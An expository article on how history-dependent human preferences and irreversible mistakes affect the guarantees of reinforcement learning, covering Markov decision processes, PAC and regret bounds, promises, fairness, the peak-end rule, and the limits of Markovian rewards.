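# Non-Markovian Human Preferences and the Learnability Guarantees of Reinforcement Learning

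## Background: decision processes, rewards and what a learning guarantee says

Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, studies how a system can learn to act by trial and error. At each step the learner observes its situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward, that measures how good the step was. Mathematicians have proved that certain learners end up acting well, or nearly as well as possible, in any world of a given class. One of the oldest assumptions in these proofs is that the reward for a step depends only on the present situation and action. Many human preferences also depend on the past. Handing a neighbour fifty pounds may repay a debt or make a gift, depending on what happened last month. Such preferences are called non-Markovian, or history-dependent. They can rank the same continuations differently after two histories that end in the same situation. How these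 preferences and permanent mistakes affect the proofs depends on exactly what was proved and where the assumptions are needed.

### The Markov decision process

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking that action. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, define the state as all the relevant information available at the moment of decision, where "relevant" means that the state and action together determine the transition probabilities and the reward. "Markovian" is therefore a property of a description of the world. A description that omits relevant information is not Markovian, but it becomes Markovian when that information is added.

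A history is the full sequence of states and actions up to the present step, (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ). A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the most general case, it can depend on the whole history and can be randomised, while a stationary policy depends only on the present state. Every learning algorithm is a history-dependent policy, since its actions depend on what it has observed so far. As Puterman and Chan point out, "Markov" in "Markov decision process" describes the rewards and transitions, so a history-dependent policy can still produce a sequence of events that is not Markovian.

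A small example will do for the rest of this section. A machine is either sound or broken.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| sound | run gently | 1 | sound |
| sound | run hard | 2 | sound or broken, probability ½ each |
| broken | repair | 0 | sound |

To compare policies, we have to reduce an endless stream of rewards to a single number, usually in one of two ways. The discounted sum, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], multiplies each later reward by a further factor of γ, a number below 1. Puterman and Chan also interpret this sum as the expected undiscounted total in a process that has a 1 − γ chance of stopping after every step. The long-run average is the limit of (1/T) · E[r₁ + … + r_T] as T grows.

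With γ = 0.9, running gently for ever has a discounted value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and an average reward of 1 per step. Running hard whenever possible is better on both measures. Its discounted value is about 13.8, and its average reward is 4/3 per step because the machine is then sound two steps in three.

Without repair, a broken machine stays broken and earns nothing. The value of running hard falls to about 3.6 as a discounted sum and to 0 as an average, and running gently is best. The two criteria can disagree. When γ is below 2/3, the discounted sum favours running hard, even though the machine eventually breaks for good, because later rewards get too little weight. The average arguably errs in the other direction, because it ignores any finite stretch of losses, however bad, and depends only on the rate of reward afterwards.

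### Why the Bellman equation needs a Markovian reward

Write V*(s) for the largest discounted sum that any policy can achieve from state s. The Bellman equation ties these values together:

V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

In words, the value of a state is the reward for the best action now plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. For the repairable machine, the value is 13.8 when sound and 12.4 when broken. Running gently from the sound state would give only 1 + 0.9 × 13.8, or about 13.4.

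Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that the equation nearly all of the learning theory relies on has exactly one solution, because applying its right-hand side to any two guesses shrinks the distance between them to at most γ times what it was. The paper also proves that a stationary policy that picks a maximising action in each state does at least as well as any policy that remembers the past. To see why, suppose a policy that remembers the whole past arrives in state s. Its expected reward now, plus the discounted V* of the next state, is a weighted average of the bracketed quantities for the various actions, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, which is V*(s). The same holds at every later step, and what remains after H steps carries a factor γᴴ, so it vanishes as H grows.

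That argument assumes that r(s, a) is the same after every history that ends in s. If the reward depends on the history, the bracket can take different values for the same state and action, and a table with one entry per state cannot hold them all. Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the state records only what is being asked for and delivered at this moment, a standard learner may settle on always making coffee or never making it, depending on how often people ask and what a cup costs. To fix this, they add a variable for "ordered and not yet served" to the state, which makes the reward Markovian again, so the Bellman equation applies. The average-reward criterion has its own Bellman equations, which also require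 the reward to be Markovian.

### Three kinds of guarantee

So far we have assumed that the decision maker knows P and r. A learner starts without knowing them and has to learn about them by acting, so "it learns" can mean several different things.

The oldest kind of guarantee is convergence. Let πₜ be the policy that the learner rates best after t steps:

V^πₜ(s) → V*(s) as t → ∞, for every state s, with probability 1

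These results guarantee that the learner is right in the limit, but Strehl, Li and Littman (2009) note in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* that classical results of this kind guarantee nothing about performance after any finite amount of experience. They also don't limit the harm done during learning, and their usual conditions can lead to harm. For instance, Gaon and Brafman's convergence theorem requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state with at least some fixed probability. On the machine without repair, such a learner is certain to break the machine eventually, and it then never returns to the sound state. Gaon and Brafman's theorem also applies to the policy that the learner could derive from its estimates. Because the learner may keep experimenting, its actual behaviour can remain worse than that policy.

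A PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct") puts a number on the experience needed. The version that Strehl and colleagues use, which goes back to Kakade, counts bad steps. With probability at least 1 − δ,

number of steps t with V^Aₜ(sₜ) < V*(sₜ) − ε ≤ F(S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/(1 − γ))

Here Aₜ is the policy the learner actually follows from step t, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, ε is the tolerated shortfall, δ is the tolerated chance of failure, and F is a polynomial. The guarantee means that the learner is nearly as good as possible on all but a limited number of steps. That limit can be large. For a well-known algorithm called R-MAX, Strehl and colleagues give a bound that grows as S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶). With two states, two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, this is eight million steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The bound covers the worst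 case, and they note that such bounds can be too conservative in practice.

The definition sets no limit on when the bad steps come or how bad they are. More importantly for what follows, it compares the learner with V*(sₜ), the best value achievable *from the state the learner is now in*. Suppose a learner runs the unrepairable machine hard on the first step and breaks it. That step was a mistake, because a value of 10 was available and the choice left at most 6.5 in expectation. From then on, the best achievable value is 0 and the learner achieves it, so the first step is the only mistake it ever makes.

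Regret does register the loss. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define it, for the average-reward setting, as

Regret(T) = T · g* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

where g* is the best long-run average. This is the reward that the best policy would have earned in T steps minus what the learner did earn. A learner that never improves loses a fixed amount per step, so its regret grows in proportion to T. The target is slower growth, since then Regret(T)/T goes to zero and the learner's average income catches up with the best. If regret grows like the square root of T, say, the loss per step is about 0.01 after ten thousand steps and 0.001 after a million.

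Jaksch and colleagues explicitly compare the learner with the optimal policy along the optimal policy's own path. The learner with the broken machine therefore loses a full unit on every later step, and its regret is linear. This makes regret the more accurate measure when mistakes last, but also the harder one to satisfy. Suppose a learner does not know whether its machine can be repaired. The repairable and unrepairable machines look the same until the first breakdown, so the learner must treat them alike until then. If it never runs the machine hard, it loses a third of a unit per step forever on the repairable machine. If it might run the machine hard, it risks losing a full unit per step forever on the unrepairable one. Whatever the algorithm, expected regret is linear on at least one of the two machines.

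Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) observe in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that regret also has limits, because a total cannot distinguish a few severe mistakes from many slight ones. In their example of drug treatment, rare severe complications and frequent minor side effects may add up to the same regret. They show that a learner with an optimal regret bound may still give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment, as long as it does so less and less often. A PAC learner may stay ε/2 below the best performance forever, and many PAC learners are designed to stop learning once they are within ε of it.

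Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound for small ε and expected regret that always grows more slowly than T, even in the simplest case of choosing repeatedly between two slot machines. To keep expected regret low in every case, the learner must keep testing the machine that looks worse, in case it is better, but to keep the number of mistakes finite it must eventually stop. They propose a stronger criterion, Uniform-PAC, which bounds the number of mistakes at every level of ε at once, and give an algorithm that meets it. Uniform-PAC implies convergence, a PAC bound and a regret bound, each with high probability. This does not contradict the impossibility result, which concerns regret in expectation.

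### Resets, and learning in one unbroken life

That algorithm works in episodes. The learner acts for a fixed number of steps, then the world returns to a start state and a new episode begins. With episodes, breaking the unrepairable machine does no lasting harm, because the learner starts each day with a new one. It loses only the rest of that day, and after a few dozen breakages it has learned what running the machine hard does.

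Resetting the environment takes no effort in a simulator, but outside one somebody has to do it. *Leave no Trace* (2017) reports that roboticists usually hand-code a routine to return the robot to where it started, or have a person put it back.

*An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) describes a world in which the first action leads to one of two regions, one with generally large rewards and one with small, and there is no way to cross between them. The learner can only guess which action to take first. To avoid penalising learners for guessing wrong, Fiechter, who gave the first polynomial guarantee for reinforcement learning in 1994, assumed that the learner could always reset, or return to the start. Resets let a learner find arbitrarily good policies in a number of trials that does not depend on the number of states, which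 is impossible in general without them.

Later work removed the resets, and Strehl and Littman explain what had to change. In a single run without resets, no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal discounted return from the initial state, because early mistakes are inevitable and discounting prevents later rewards from making up for them. Kearns and Singh therefore asked for a good policy from the state in which the learner ends up, and Kakade counted bad steps, judging each from the learner's state at that step. These guarantees hold without resets partly because they don't count the loss from earlier mistakes that left the learner in a worse state.

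Some researchers want to go further and drop the model altogether. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that real settings never let a learner revisit an earlier state. They replace the Markov decision process with a "history process", in which the next observation may depend on everything that has happened. They then judge a learner by how much better some alternative policy would have done from each situation the learner reached. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, use the same formalism for systems that go on learning after deployment, where they say resets are rarely possible. But this measure shares a weakness with the PAC count, since a learner that wrecks the machine is penalised when it does so and not afterwards. The formalism also still assigns rewards one action and one observation at a time, although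 it lets observations depend on the whole history.

Most of the guarantees above rely on two assumptions. The first is that the reward is Markovian in the state the learner sees. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, points out that a person may keep track of a quite different state in their head and attach rewards to that. In the machine example, this assumption fails if the owner never forgives a breakdown, because the owner then values a repaired machine less than one that never broke down, even though both now work. The second assumption is that mistakes are recoverable, either because the environment offers a way back or because someone restarts it. This assumption fails if the machine can't be repaired.

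## When a preference depends on the past

An owner who never forgives a breakdown has a reason to run the machine gently while its record is clean. Once the machine has broken down and been repaired, the owner has no clean record to protect and may as well run it hard. The machine is in the same sound state in both cases, but the owner's ranking of the two plans has reversed. A preference that reverses in this way is history-dependent, and we can use such reversals as a test.

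### The two-histories test

Fix a description of the state. Take two histories, h and k, that end in the same state s. Then take two continuations, c and d, each a full sequence of actions and states that could follow s, and write hc for the course of events in which c follows h. A preference is history-dependent, relative to that description, if for some choice of h, k, c and d

hc is at least as good as hd, but kc is worse than kd.

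A Markovian reward can't produce this pattern. Let U be the discounted sum of rewards over the whole course, G the discounted sum counted from s onwards, and m the number of steps in h. Then

U(hc) − U(hd) = γᵐ · [G(c) − G(d)]

because the rewards earned during h appear in both totals and cancel. For k, only the exponent changes. Since γ is positive, c beats d after both histories or after neither. A single reversal therefore proves that no Markovian reward on that description fits the preference. Finding no reversal proves less. Someone might rank three outcomes in the same order after both histories, but give up the middle one for a gamble between the other two after only one of them. The continuations should therefore include gambles.

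Now suppose an agent borrows a tool to finish a shelf and promises to return it within three steps. Finishing the shelf takes one step and returning the tool takes another. The state records who has the tool and how much of the shelf is done. In one history the agent has only just borrowed the tool. In the other it borrowed the tool two steps ago and has done nothing since. If keeping the promise matters more than the shelf, the ranking reverses:

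| History | Return the tool now | Finish the shelf, then return the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps left | on time, no shelf | on time, shelf finished (better) |
| One step left | on time, no shelf (better) | late, shelf finished |

The past still matters after the agent returns the tool. The owner has it back whether the agent was on time or late, but the agent owes an apology only if it was late.

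Fair sharing can also depend on the past. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) imagine handing out 24 doughnuts to three children, who eat each one as soon as they get it. Suppose one doughnut is left, and one child has had seven while the other two have had eight each. The last doughnut should go to the child who has had seven, but the plates are all empty, so they don't show which child that is.

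Destroying a unique object is a less straightforward case. If an agent smashes a statue, it leaves the same empty plinth as if nobody had ever made the statue. Most people would call the first history worse, but a Markovian reward can capture that preference by subtracting 100 points for the action "smash" in the state "statue standing". The two histories then get different totals although they end in the same state. The test for history dependence is whether the past changes what the owner wants to happen next. If no statue ever stood there, the owner may welcome a new one, but if the agent smashed the original, the owner may prefer an empty plinth to a copy that passes for it. That preference is history-dependent, unlike that of an owner who counts the loss once and then wants the same things in either case.

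Alamdari and colleagues also describe two ways to deliver 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries. One plan sends 20,000 a month to the first country for two months, then does the same for the second. The other sends 10,000 a month to each for four months. Each country gets 40,000 under either plan, but the second may seem fairer because early doses protect health and both countries get some. A monthly penalty for the gap between the countries' totals is Markovian if the state records how many doses each has received so far, but if the state records only this month's shipments, the same penalty depends on earlier ones too.

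### Why the past might matter in itself

Philosophers have long argued over whether history matters in this way. Nozick (1974), in *Distributive Justice*, calls a principle of justice historical if it makes the justice of a distribution depend on how the distribution came about. An end-state principle looks only at who has what. In Nozick's example, a thief isn't entitled to the money he stole, even though his victims could have given it to him. Under the test, a gift and a theft can lead to the same holdings, but taking the money back is just only if it was stolen. Nozick argues that most people already think historically about punishment, since they judge whether someone belongs in prison by what that person did.

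The test covers more than Nozick's historical principles. A rule that gives someone more now to make up for having had less earlier is still an end-state rule for Nozick, because it depends only on amounts. Under the test it is history-dependent, because it is the same rule as the one for the last doughnut. An egalitarian who rejects all of Nozick's views on property may therefore need to remember the past as much as Nozick does.

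Promises depend on the past even more directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains that a promise seems to create an obligation by a mere act of will, and that the promisor owes it only to the promisee. Ross, in *What Makes Right Actions Right*, observes that an ordinary person keeping a promise thinks "much more of the past than of the future". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that the promisee gains temporary authority over what the promisor does in the matter. If so, the tool's owner can presumably also release the borrower, and that release has to be remembered too.

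Philosophers disagree about where the obligation to keep a promise comes from, and the answer affects whether the preference is history-dependent. Some theories trace the obligation to the expectations the promise raised. The relevant fact may then be in the owner's mind now, so including those expectations in the state could make the preference Markovian. The same is true if broken promises are bad only because they damage trust. It is harder to explain in this way why we should keep a promise to someone who has died, if nobody else knew about it. People who think we should keep it seem to care about the past itself and not just its present effects.

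Velleman, in *Well-Being and Time* (1991), makes a similar argument about whole lives. He compares two lives with the same total of momentary well-being, one that rises from a deprived childhood to a contented old age and one that declines in the opposite direction. Velleman thinks that most people would call the rising life better, and that this view is at least reasonable. If a life's value were the sum of its momentary well-being, the two lives would have to be equally good.

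One reply, which Velleman discusses in connection with the philosopher Michael Slote, is that goods count for more when they come late in life. A reward could capture that without any memory beyond the person's age. But Velleman suspects that a politician who had to choose between ten years of success in his thirties and ten in his fifties, knowing nothing else about his life, would be indifferent. The politician would care about how the success relates to the rest of his life. Years of political struggle might end in an election victory or in a lottery win and early retirement. Both could bring the same well-being at every moment, but only the election makes the struggle worthwhile. That difference between the two endings would disappear for someone who had never struggled. The reward would therefore have to depend on what happened earlier and not just on how good it felt. Velleman concludes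 that no formula applied to amounts of well-being can give the value of a life, even if it takes their order into account.

### Three similar problems

History can also matter to a learner when the preference doesn't depend on it, for example when the world's dynamics do. If a drill wears out after a hundred uses and the state doesn't count them, the learner will mispredict what happens next. The wear can change which action is best, but it doesn't change how the owner ranks complete sequences of events, which is why the test compares continuations and not actions. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) studies how to learn history-dependent rewards from ratings of an agent's behaviour, and keeps the two problems apart by assuming that the environment is Markovian.

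Another possibility is partial observation, where the relevant fact is about the present but the learner can't see it. If the tool is in a closed box, the learner has to remember which box, but anyone who opens the box doesn't need to remember. However, inspecting the tool won't reveal whether its holder promised to give it back.

In practice, it is hard to tell a preference that depends on the past from one that only seems to because the state leaves out a present fact. In one task that Early and colleagues use, a treasure gives a reward only if the agent has already collected a key. Whether the agent has the key is a present fact, but the state records only the agent's position, so to the learner the reward seems to depend on where the agent has been. Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, use one formalism both for missing features and for tasks with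 a required order, such as shutting down a nuclear power plant in an emergency. The remedies can still differ, since a better sensor may supply a missing feature, but keeping a promise requires a record of what was promised.

Irreversible dynamics are also different from a preference that depends on the past. The machine without repair is Markovian, because once it breaks it earns nothing, regardless of what happened before. The tool can go back and forth between agent and owner any number of times, so nothing physical is irreversible, but the agent can't undo a broken promise by returning the tool later.

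### When memory distorts the verdict

A verdict can also depend on history because the judge remembers badly. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students held the other hand in water at the same temperature for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to about 15 °C. The order of the trials varied between students. On a discomfort scale from 0 to 14, the average was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials and fell by 2.65 during the last 30 seconds of the longer one.

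The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one. Of the 21 whose discomfort had fallen by at least two points, 17 chose it, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a replication without the live discomfort ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

These results fit the peak-end rule from psychology, under which people judge a past episode mainly by its most intense moment and its last one, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Kahneman and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people judged someone else's discomfort from a series of ratings. Ratings of 2, 5, 8 and 4 seemed less bad to them than 2, 5 and 8 alone.

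A judge who follows this rule can fail the two-histories test. Suppose the judge averages the pain levels at the worst moment and the last moment, and prefers a lower score. Two patients are now at level 2, but one reached 8 earlier and the other has never been above 2. One treatment brings pain of 7 and then 1, and the other brings 4 and then 3.

| Worst pain so far | 7, then 1 | 4, then 3 |
|---|---|---|
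| 8 | (8 + 1)/2 = 4.5 (better) | (8 + 3)/2 = 5.5 |
| 2 | (7 + 1)/2 = 4 | (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5 (better) |

The judge picks the treatment with more total pain for the patient who has already suffered more. This is as much a reversal as the one with the borrowed tool. So the test can detect that a preference depends on the past, but it can't determine whether that dependence is a value or a mistake.

Such distortions also occur outside the laboratory, though the effects can be modest. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, randomly assigned 682 patients to a standard examination or to one in which the instrument's tip stayed still in the rectum for up to three minutes at the end. The second group had less pain in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and remembered less discomfort overall (4.4 against 4.9). In the following years, 53% of them came back for another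 colonoscopy, against 48% of the others. The difference in return rates was statistically significant only after adjustment for the patients' earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and its findings.

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) pooled 174 effect sizes and found a strong correlation, 0.58, between the peak and end of an experience and people's later evaluations of it. Duration had almost no effect. But the average of all the moments had a similar effect to the peak and end, so the correlation alone doesn't show that people ignore everything else. The peak-end effect may also depend on the setting. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) cites evidence that it weakens over weeks, and that people's evaluations of ordinary days follow the day's average feeling more closely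 than its peak and end.

Kahneman and colleagues call the choice of the long cold-water trial a mistake, with good reason. Most of the students wrongly thought that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, and none mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. Kahneman and colleagues also doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds, although they didn't test this. In contrast, the owner who wants the tool back on time remembers what happened correctly and can say exactly which past event matters. A preference has a much better claim to be a value if the person still holds it when given an accurate account of what happened and can point to something in that account that explains it.

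Velleman's rising life is harder to classify. It ends well, so the peak-end rule could make people prefer it even if the shape of a life had no value. In *Happy Endings and Illusions of Narrative Coherence*, Trout sets Velleman's view against the psychological findings. The election and the lottery are stronger evidence for Velleman because they can bring the same well-being at every moment, in which case the peak-end rule predicts no preference between them.

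The rule that extra misery makes an experience worse and extra pleasure makes it better is also disputed in principle. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) treat it as a matter of logic, but Velleman thinks a person can rationally be willing to die with a few good weeks still to come if that makes a better ending. The rule is convincing for a minute of cold water, where only the pain matters, but much less so for a whole life.

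Even when we can trace a preference to a faulty memory, it isn't obvious that we should overrule it. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain for a better memory, but that most who had tried both procedures would choose the longer one again. They leave open which preference should count. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, argues that doctors who prolong a procedure for this reason without telling the patient fail to respect the patient's autonomy. Telling the patient might remove the benefit, but the colonoscopy trial did not test this. The same question of whether to overrule a preference arises for systems that learn from people's ratings. Early and colleagues note that a rating may depend on the past because of a bias or for a good reason that the state leaves out, and a model that only fits the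 ratings will reproduce both kinds of dependence.

### Putting the history into the state

One might object that no preference is really non-Markovian. Puterman and Chan define a state as all the relevant information, so if the past is relevant, it belongs in the state. We can always define the state as the full history so far, and any reward that depends on the history then depends only on the present state.

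This is correct, but whether a preference is Markovian depends on how the state is described, which is why the test starts by fixing a description. If the state is the full history, two different histories never end in the same state, so there is nothing to compare and every preference passes the test trivially.

For the same reason, the learner never sees the same state twice within one unbroken run, so it can't try an action there again and average the results. The number of states also grows exponentially with the length of the history. With ten physical states and four actions, there are about 10¹⁶ possible sequences of ten state-action pairs, so a guarantee that depends on the number of states is useless at that scale.

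It is better to add only what the reward still needs to know. Early and colleagues express the value of a course of events in this form (they write h for the memory state, here m):

G = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, mₜ₊₁), where mₜ₊₁ = δ(mₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

The function δ updates the memory state after each step. Rens and Raskin pair each world state with a memory state and show that every strategy has the same expected value in this product process as in the original problem. The reward is then Markovian again, as it was for the coffee robot. For the borrowed tool, five memory states are enough: no promise outstanding, three steps left, two left, one left, and promise broken.

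But someone has to know what to remember, and Early and colleagues point out that designers usually don't know this in advance. A designer who knows that promises need a memory state, and that the owner can release the borrower, already knows something about what people value.

The memory also multiplies the number of states. One promise multiplies it by up to five, and ten independent promises by up to 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million. The R-MAX bound grows with the square of the number of states, so a single promise could raise it 25-fold. This increase overstates the extra experience needed by a learner that is given the rules for updating the memory, because the tool behaves the same way whatever the agent has promised.

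The enlarged state also limits which states the agent can revisit. The agent can return the tool repeatedly, but after one broken promise it can never get back to "tool returned, no promise ever broken". Rens and Raskin avoid this problem by assuming that someone can reset both the environment and the memory to their starting points, but with a real owner, putting the tool back does not undo the broken promise.

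## What a Markovian reward cannot express

No Markovian reward can fit the tool owner's preference unless the state records the promise. Researchers studying which other preferences have this problem have mostly started from the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. The hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

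### From preferences to rewards

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference between courses of events, including gambles between them. They begin with four conditions from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

- Completeness: given any two options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
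- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a gamble between A and C is at least as good as a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

People dispute these conditions. For example, someone may be unable to compare justice with mercy, which is different from being indifferent between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals that don't involve such incomparable values.

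If a preference meets all four conditions, we can give every course of events a utility, u, so that the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. A reward follows immediately. After history h, pay for the next step t whatever it adds to the utility:

r(t; h) = u(ht) − u(h)

These payments add up to the utility of the whole course. In this loose sense the reward hypothesis is true of every goal that meets the four conditions, but the reward may depend on the entire history. To get a Markovian reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utility, it amounts to

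u(th) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Putting a step t in front of a course h multiplies the utility of h by a discount between 0 and 1 and adds a reward. The discount and the reward can differ from step to step, but they do not depend on h. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference has a Markovian reward of this kind if and only if it meets all five conditions.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proposed the memoryless axiom, which is the part of the fifth condition that rules out memory. Under this axiom, A is at least as good as B exactly when tA is at least as good as tB, so putting the same step t in front of two courses never changes which is better. Given the first four conditions, the axiom is equivalent to the fifth, except that it allows discounts above 1.

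The owner's preferences in the borrowed-tool example violate the memoryless axiom. When the agent has just borrowed the tool, the owner prefers that it finish the shelf before returning the tool. The axiom lets us add or remove the same opening steps in both courses without changing which is better, so finishing the shelf first must still be better if the agent borrows the tool and then idles for two steps. But the agent has then used two of its three steps, and finishing the shelf would make the return late, so the owner prefers to have the tool back at once. An owner can have this preference and still satisfy all four classical conditions.

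In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) ranks "prospects", each of which combines a state with a policy to follow from there, and explicitly assumes "Markov preference", meaning that the ranking doesn't depend on the time or the history. One of the paper's defences is that typical learning systems choose their actions from the present state alone, so a designer might accept the limit as part of the design. That may be a good reason to build a simple agent, but it isn't evidence that people's preferences are Markovian.

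Pitis uses this assumption and seven axioms to derive a version of the Bellman equation in which the discount depends on the state and action, and can exceed 1 as long as the distant future still counts for less and less. A fixed discount can fail to represent preferences even when they don't depend on the past. Pitis imagines someone walking forever along a cliff with a low path worth 100, a middle path worth 0 and a high path worth 50. The walker can jump down but can't climb back up. If we fix the discount at 0.9 and choose rewards for the three paths that match the values of the low path and of several routes that jump down, the high path comes out worse than the middle one. Letting the discount vary removes the problem. Pitis also proves that a reward with a fixed discount can always match the value of the best policy, but it may rank suboptimal policies incorrectly.

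### Rules about whole policies

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) hold the world and its states fixed and ask what a designer can convey to a learner by choosing rewards. The designer may have in mind a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories of a given length. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if all of those policies are optimal and no others are. To express a ranking, it must reproduce every comparison in it. They prove that each kind of task includes some that no Markovian reward can express. One example is the rule "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the designer accepts any of the four directions but no policy that mixes them.

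Their simplest proof needs only two states and two actions, a and b. Suppose that either action takes the agent to the other state, and that Alice accepts only the two "opposite" policies:

| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | yes |
| b | a | yes |
| a | a | no |
| b | b | no |

An optimal policy must take a best action in each state. If "a in state 1, b in state 2" and "b in state 1, a in state 2" are both optimal, then a and b tie in both states, so all four policies are optimal, including the two that Alice rejects.

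Alice can't escape by letting the acceptable policies differ in value. Each policy's value is the sum of one part that depends on its action in state 1 and another that depends on its action in state 2, so

V(a, b) + V(b, a) = V(a, a) + V(b, b)

If both opposite policies were better than both matching ones, the left side would be larger than the right.

A Markovian reward fails here because it has to score the actions in the two states separately, while Alice's verdict on an action in one state depends on what the policy does in the other. This failure doesn't itself involve memory, since an agent can follow either acceptable policy without remembering anything. Memory becomes relevant if Alice judges what the agent has actually done. Bowling and colleagues read the example this way: after action a in state 1 she wants b in state 2, and after b she wants a, which breaks their fifth condition.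 If we add the agent's last action to the state, a Markovian reward can express what she wants by rewarding each change of action.

Abel and colleagues also describe a task that no reward can express, in which Alice cares what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. But Pitis excludes such preferences from the start, as do Bowling and colleagues, because the policies Alice wants to tell apart lead to exactly the same events.

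Alice can find out in advance whether a suitable reward exists. Let ρ(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The value of the policy is then

V = Σ ρ(s, a) · r(s, a)

Because this is linear in the unknown rewards, each of Alice's requirements becomes a linear equation or inequality. Linear programming then either finds rewards that satisfy them all or shows that none exist. If Alice specifies a set of acceptable policies, they only need to be compared with the unacceptable policies that differ from one of them in a single state. The running time is polynomial in the size of the world and of Alice's list, though a full ranking of policies can be exponentially long.

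Abel and colleagues used this method on small worlds, usually with four states and three actions, testing 200 random sets of acceptable policies in each setting. Nearly every setting had some sets that no Markovian reward could express. The share of sets that a Markovian reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

The method requires Alice to know how the world works. Abel and colleagues show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several worlds even though no single reward works in all of them. If Alice doesn't know which of these worlds the learner will face, she has no reward that is sure to work.

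### Several aims, risk and what is possible

Whether a reward "expresses" a task depends on what we require the reward to do. Skalse and Abate (2023) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a reward can make any one policy optimal if that policy picks a single action in each state. For example, the reward could be 1 for each of the policy's actions and 0 for all others. Skalse and Abate set a stricter requirement, that the reward rank all policies correctly. In complex problems a learner rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to guide its choice among the rest.

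A Markovian reward can provably express a task with several aims only if the task ranks policies by a weighted sum of the aims' expected totals. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes maximising whichever aim is doing worst, and maximising one aim only after another has reached a threshold. Suppose one policy earns 10 for Ann and nothing for Ben, and another does the opposite. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives each person an expected 5. A rule that maximises the lower of the two expected totals therefore ranks the coin toss above either policy. But any reward values the toss at the average of the two policies' values, so it can't rank the toss above both.

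Risk aversion causes a related problem. Many people would prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this by applying a concave function to the total reward, so that each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markovian reward can reproduce such a function over all conceivable sequences of events when the discount factor is at least 0.5. A Markovian reward that ranks those sequences in the same order as the original can only rescale the original total or add a constant to it.

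They explain this partly by memory, since whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent already has. A suitable reward can exist in a tree-shaped world, where only one route leads to each state, so the whole past can be read from the state. Even there, the designer would need detailed knowledge of the world to construct the reward.

Bowling and colleagues give an example in which the best choice depends on an earlier payment. The agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between a further 0 and 1. Its goal is to maximize the average total minus a penalty proportional to the total's variance. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should take 1 after receiving 0, and 0 after receiving 1, so that the total is always 1. When both first payments are equally likely, this beats always taking 1 if the penalty exceeds 2 per unit of variance. The agent can't follow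 this rule without knowing the first payment.

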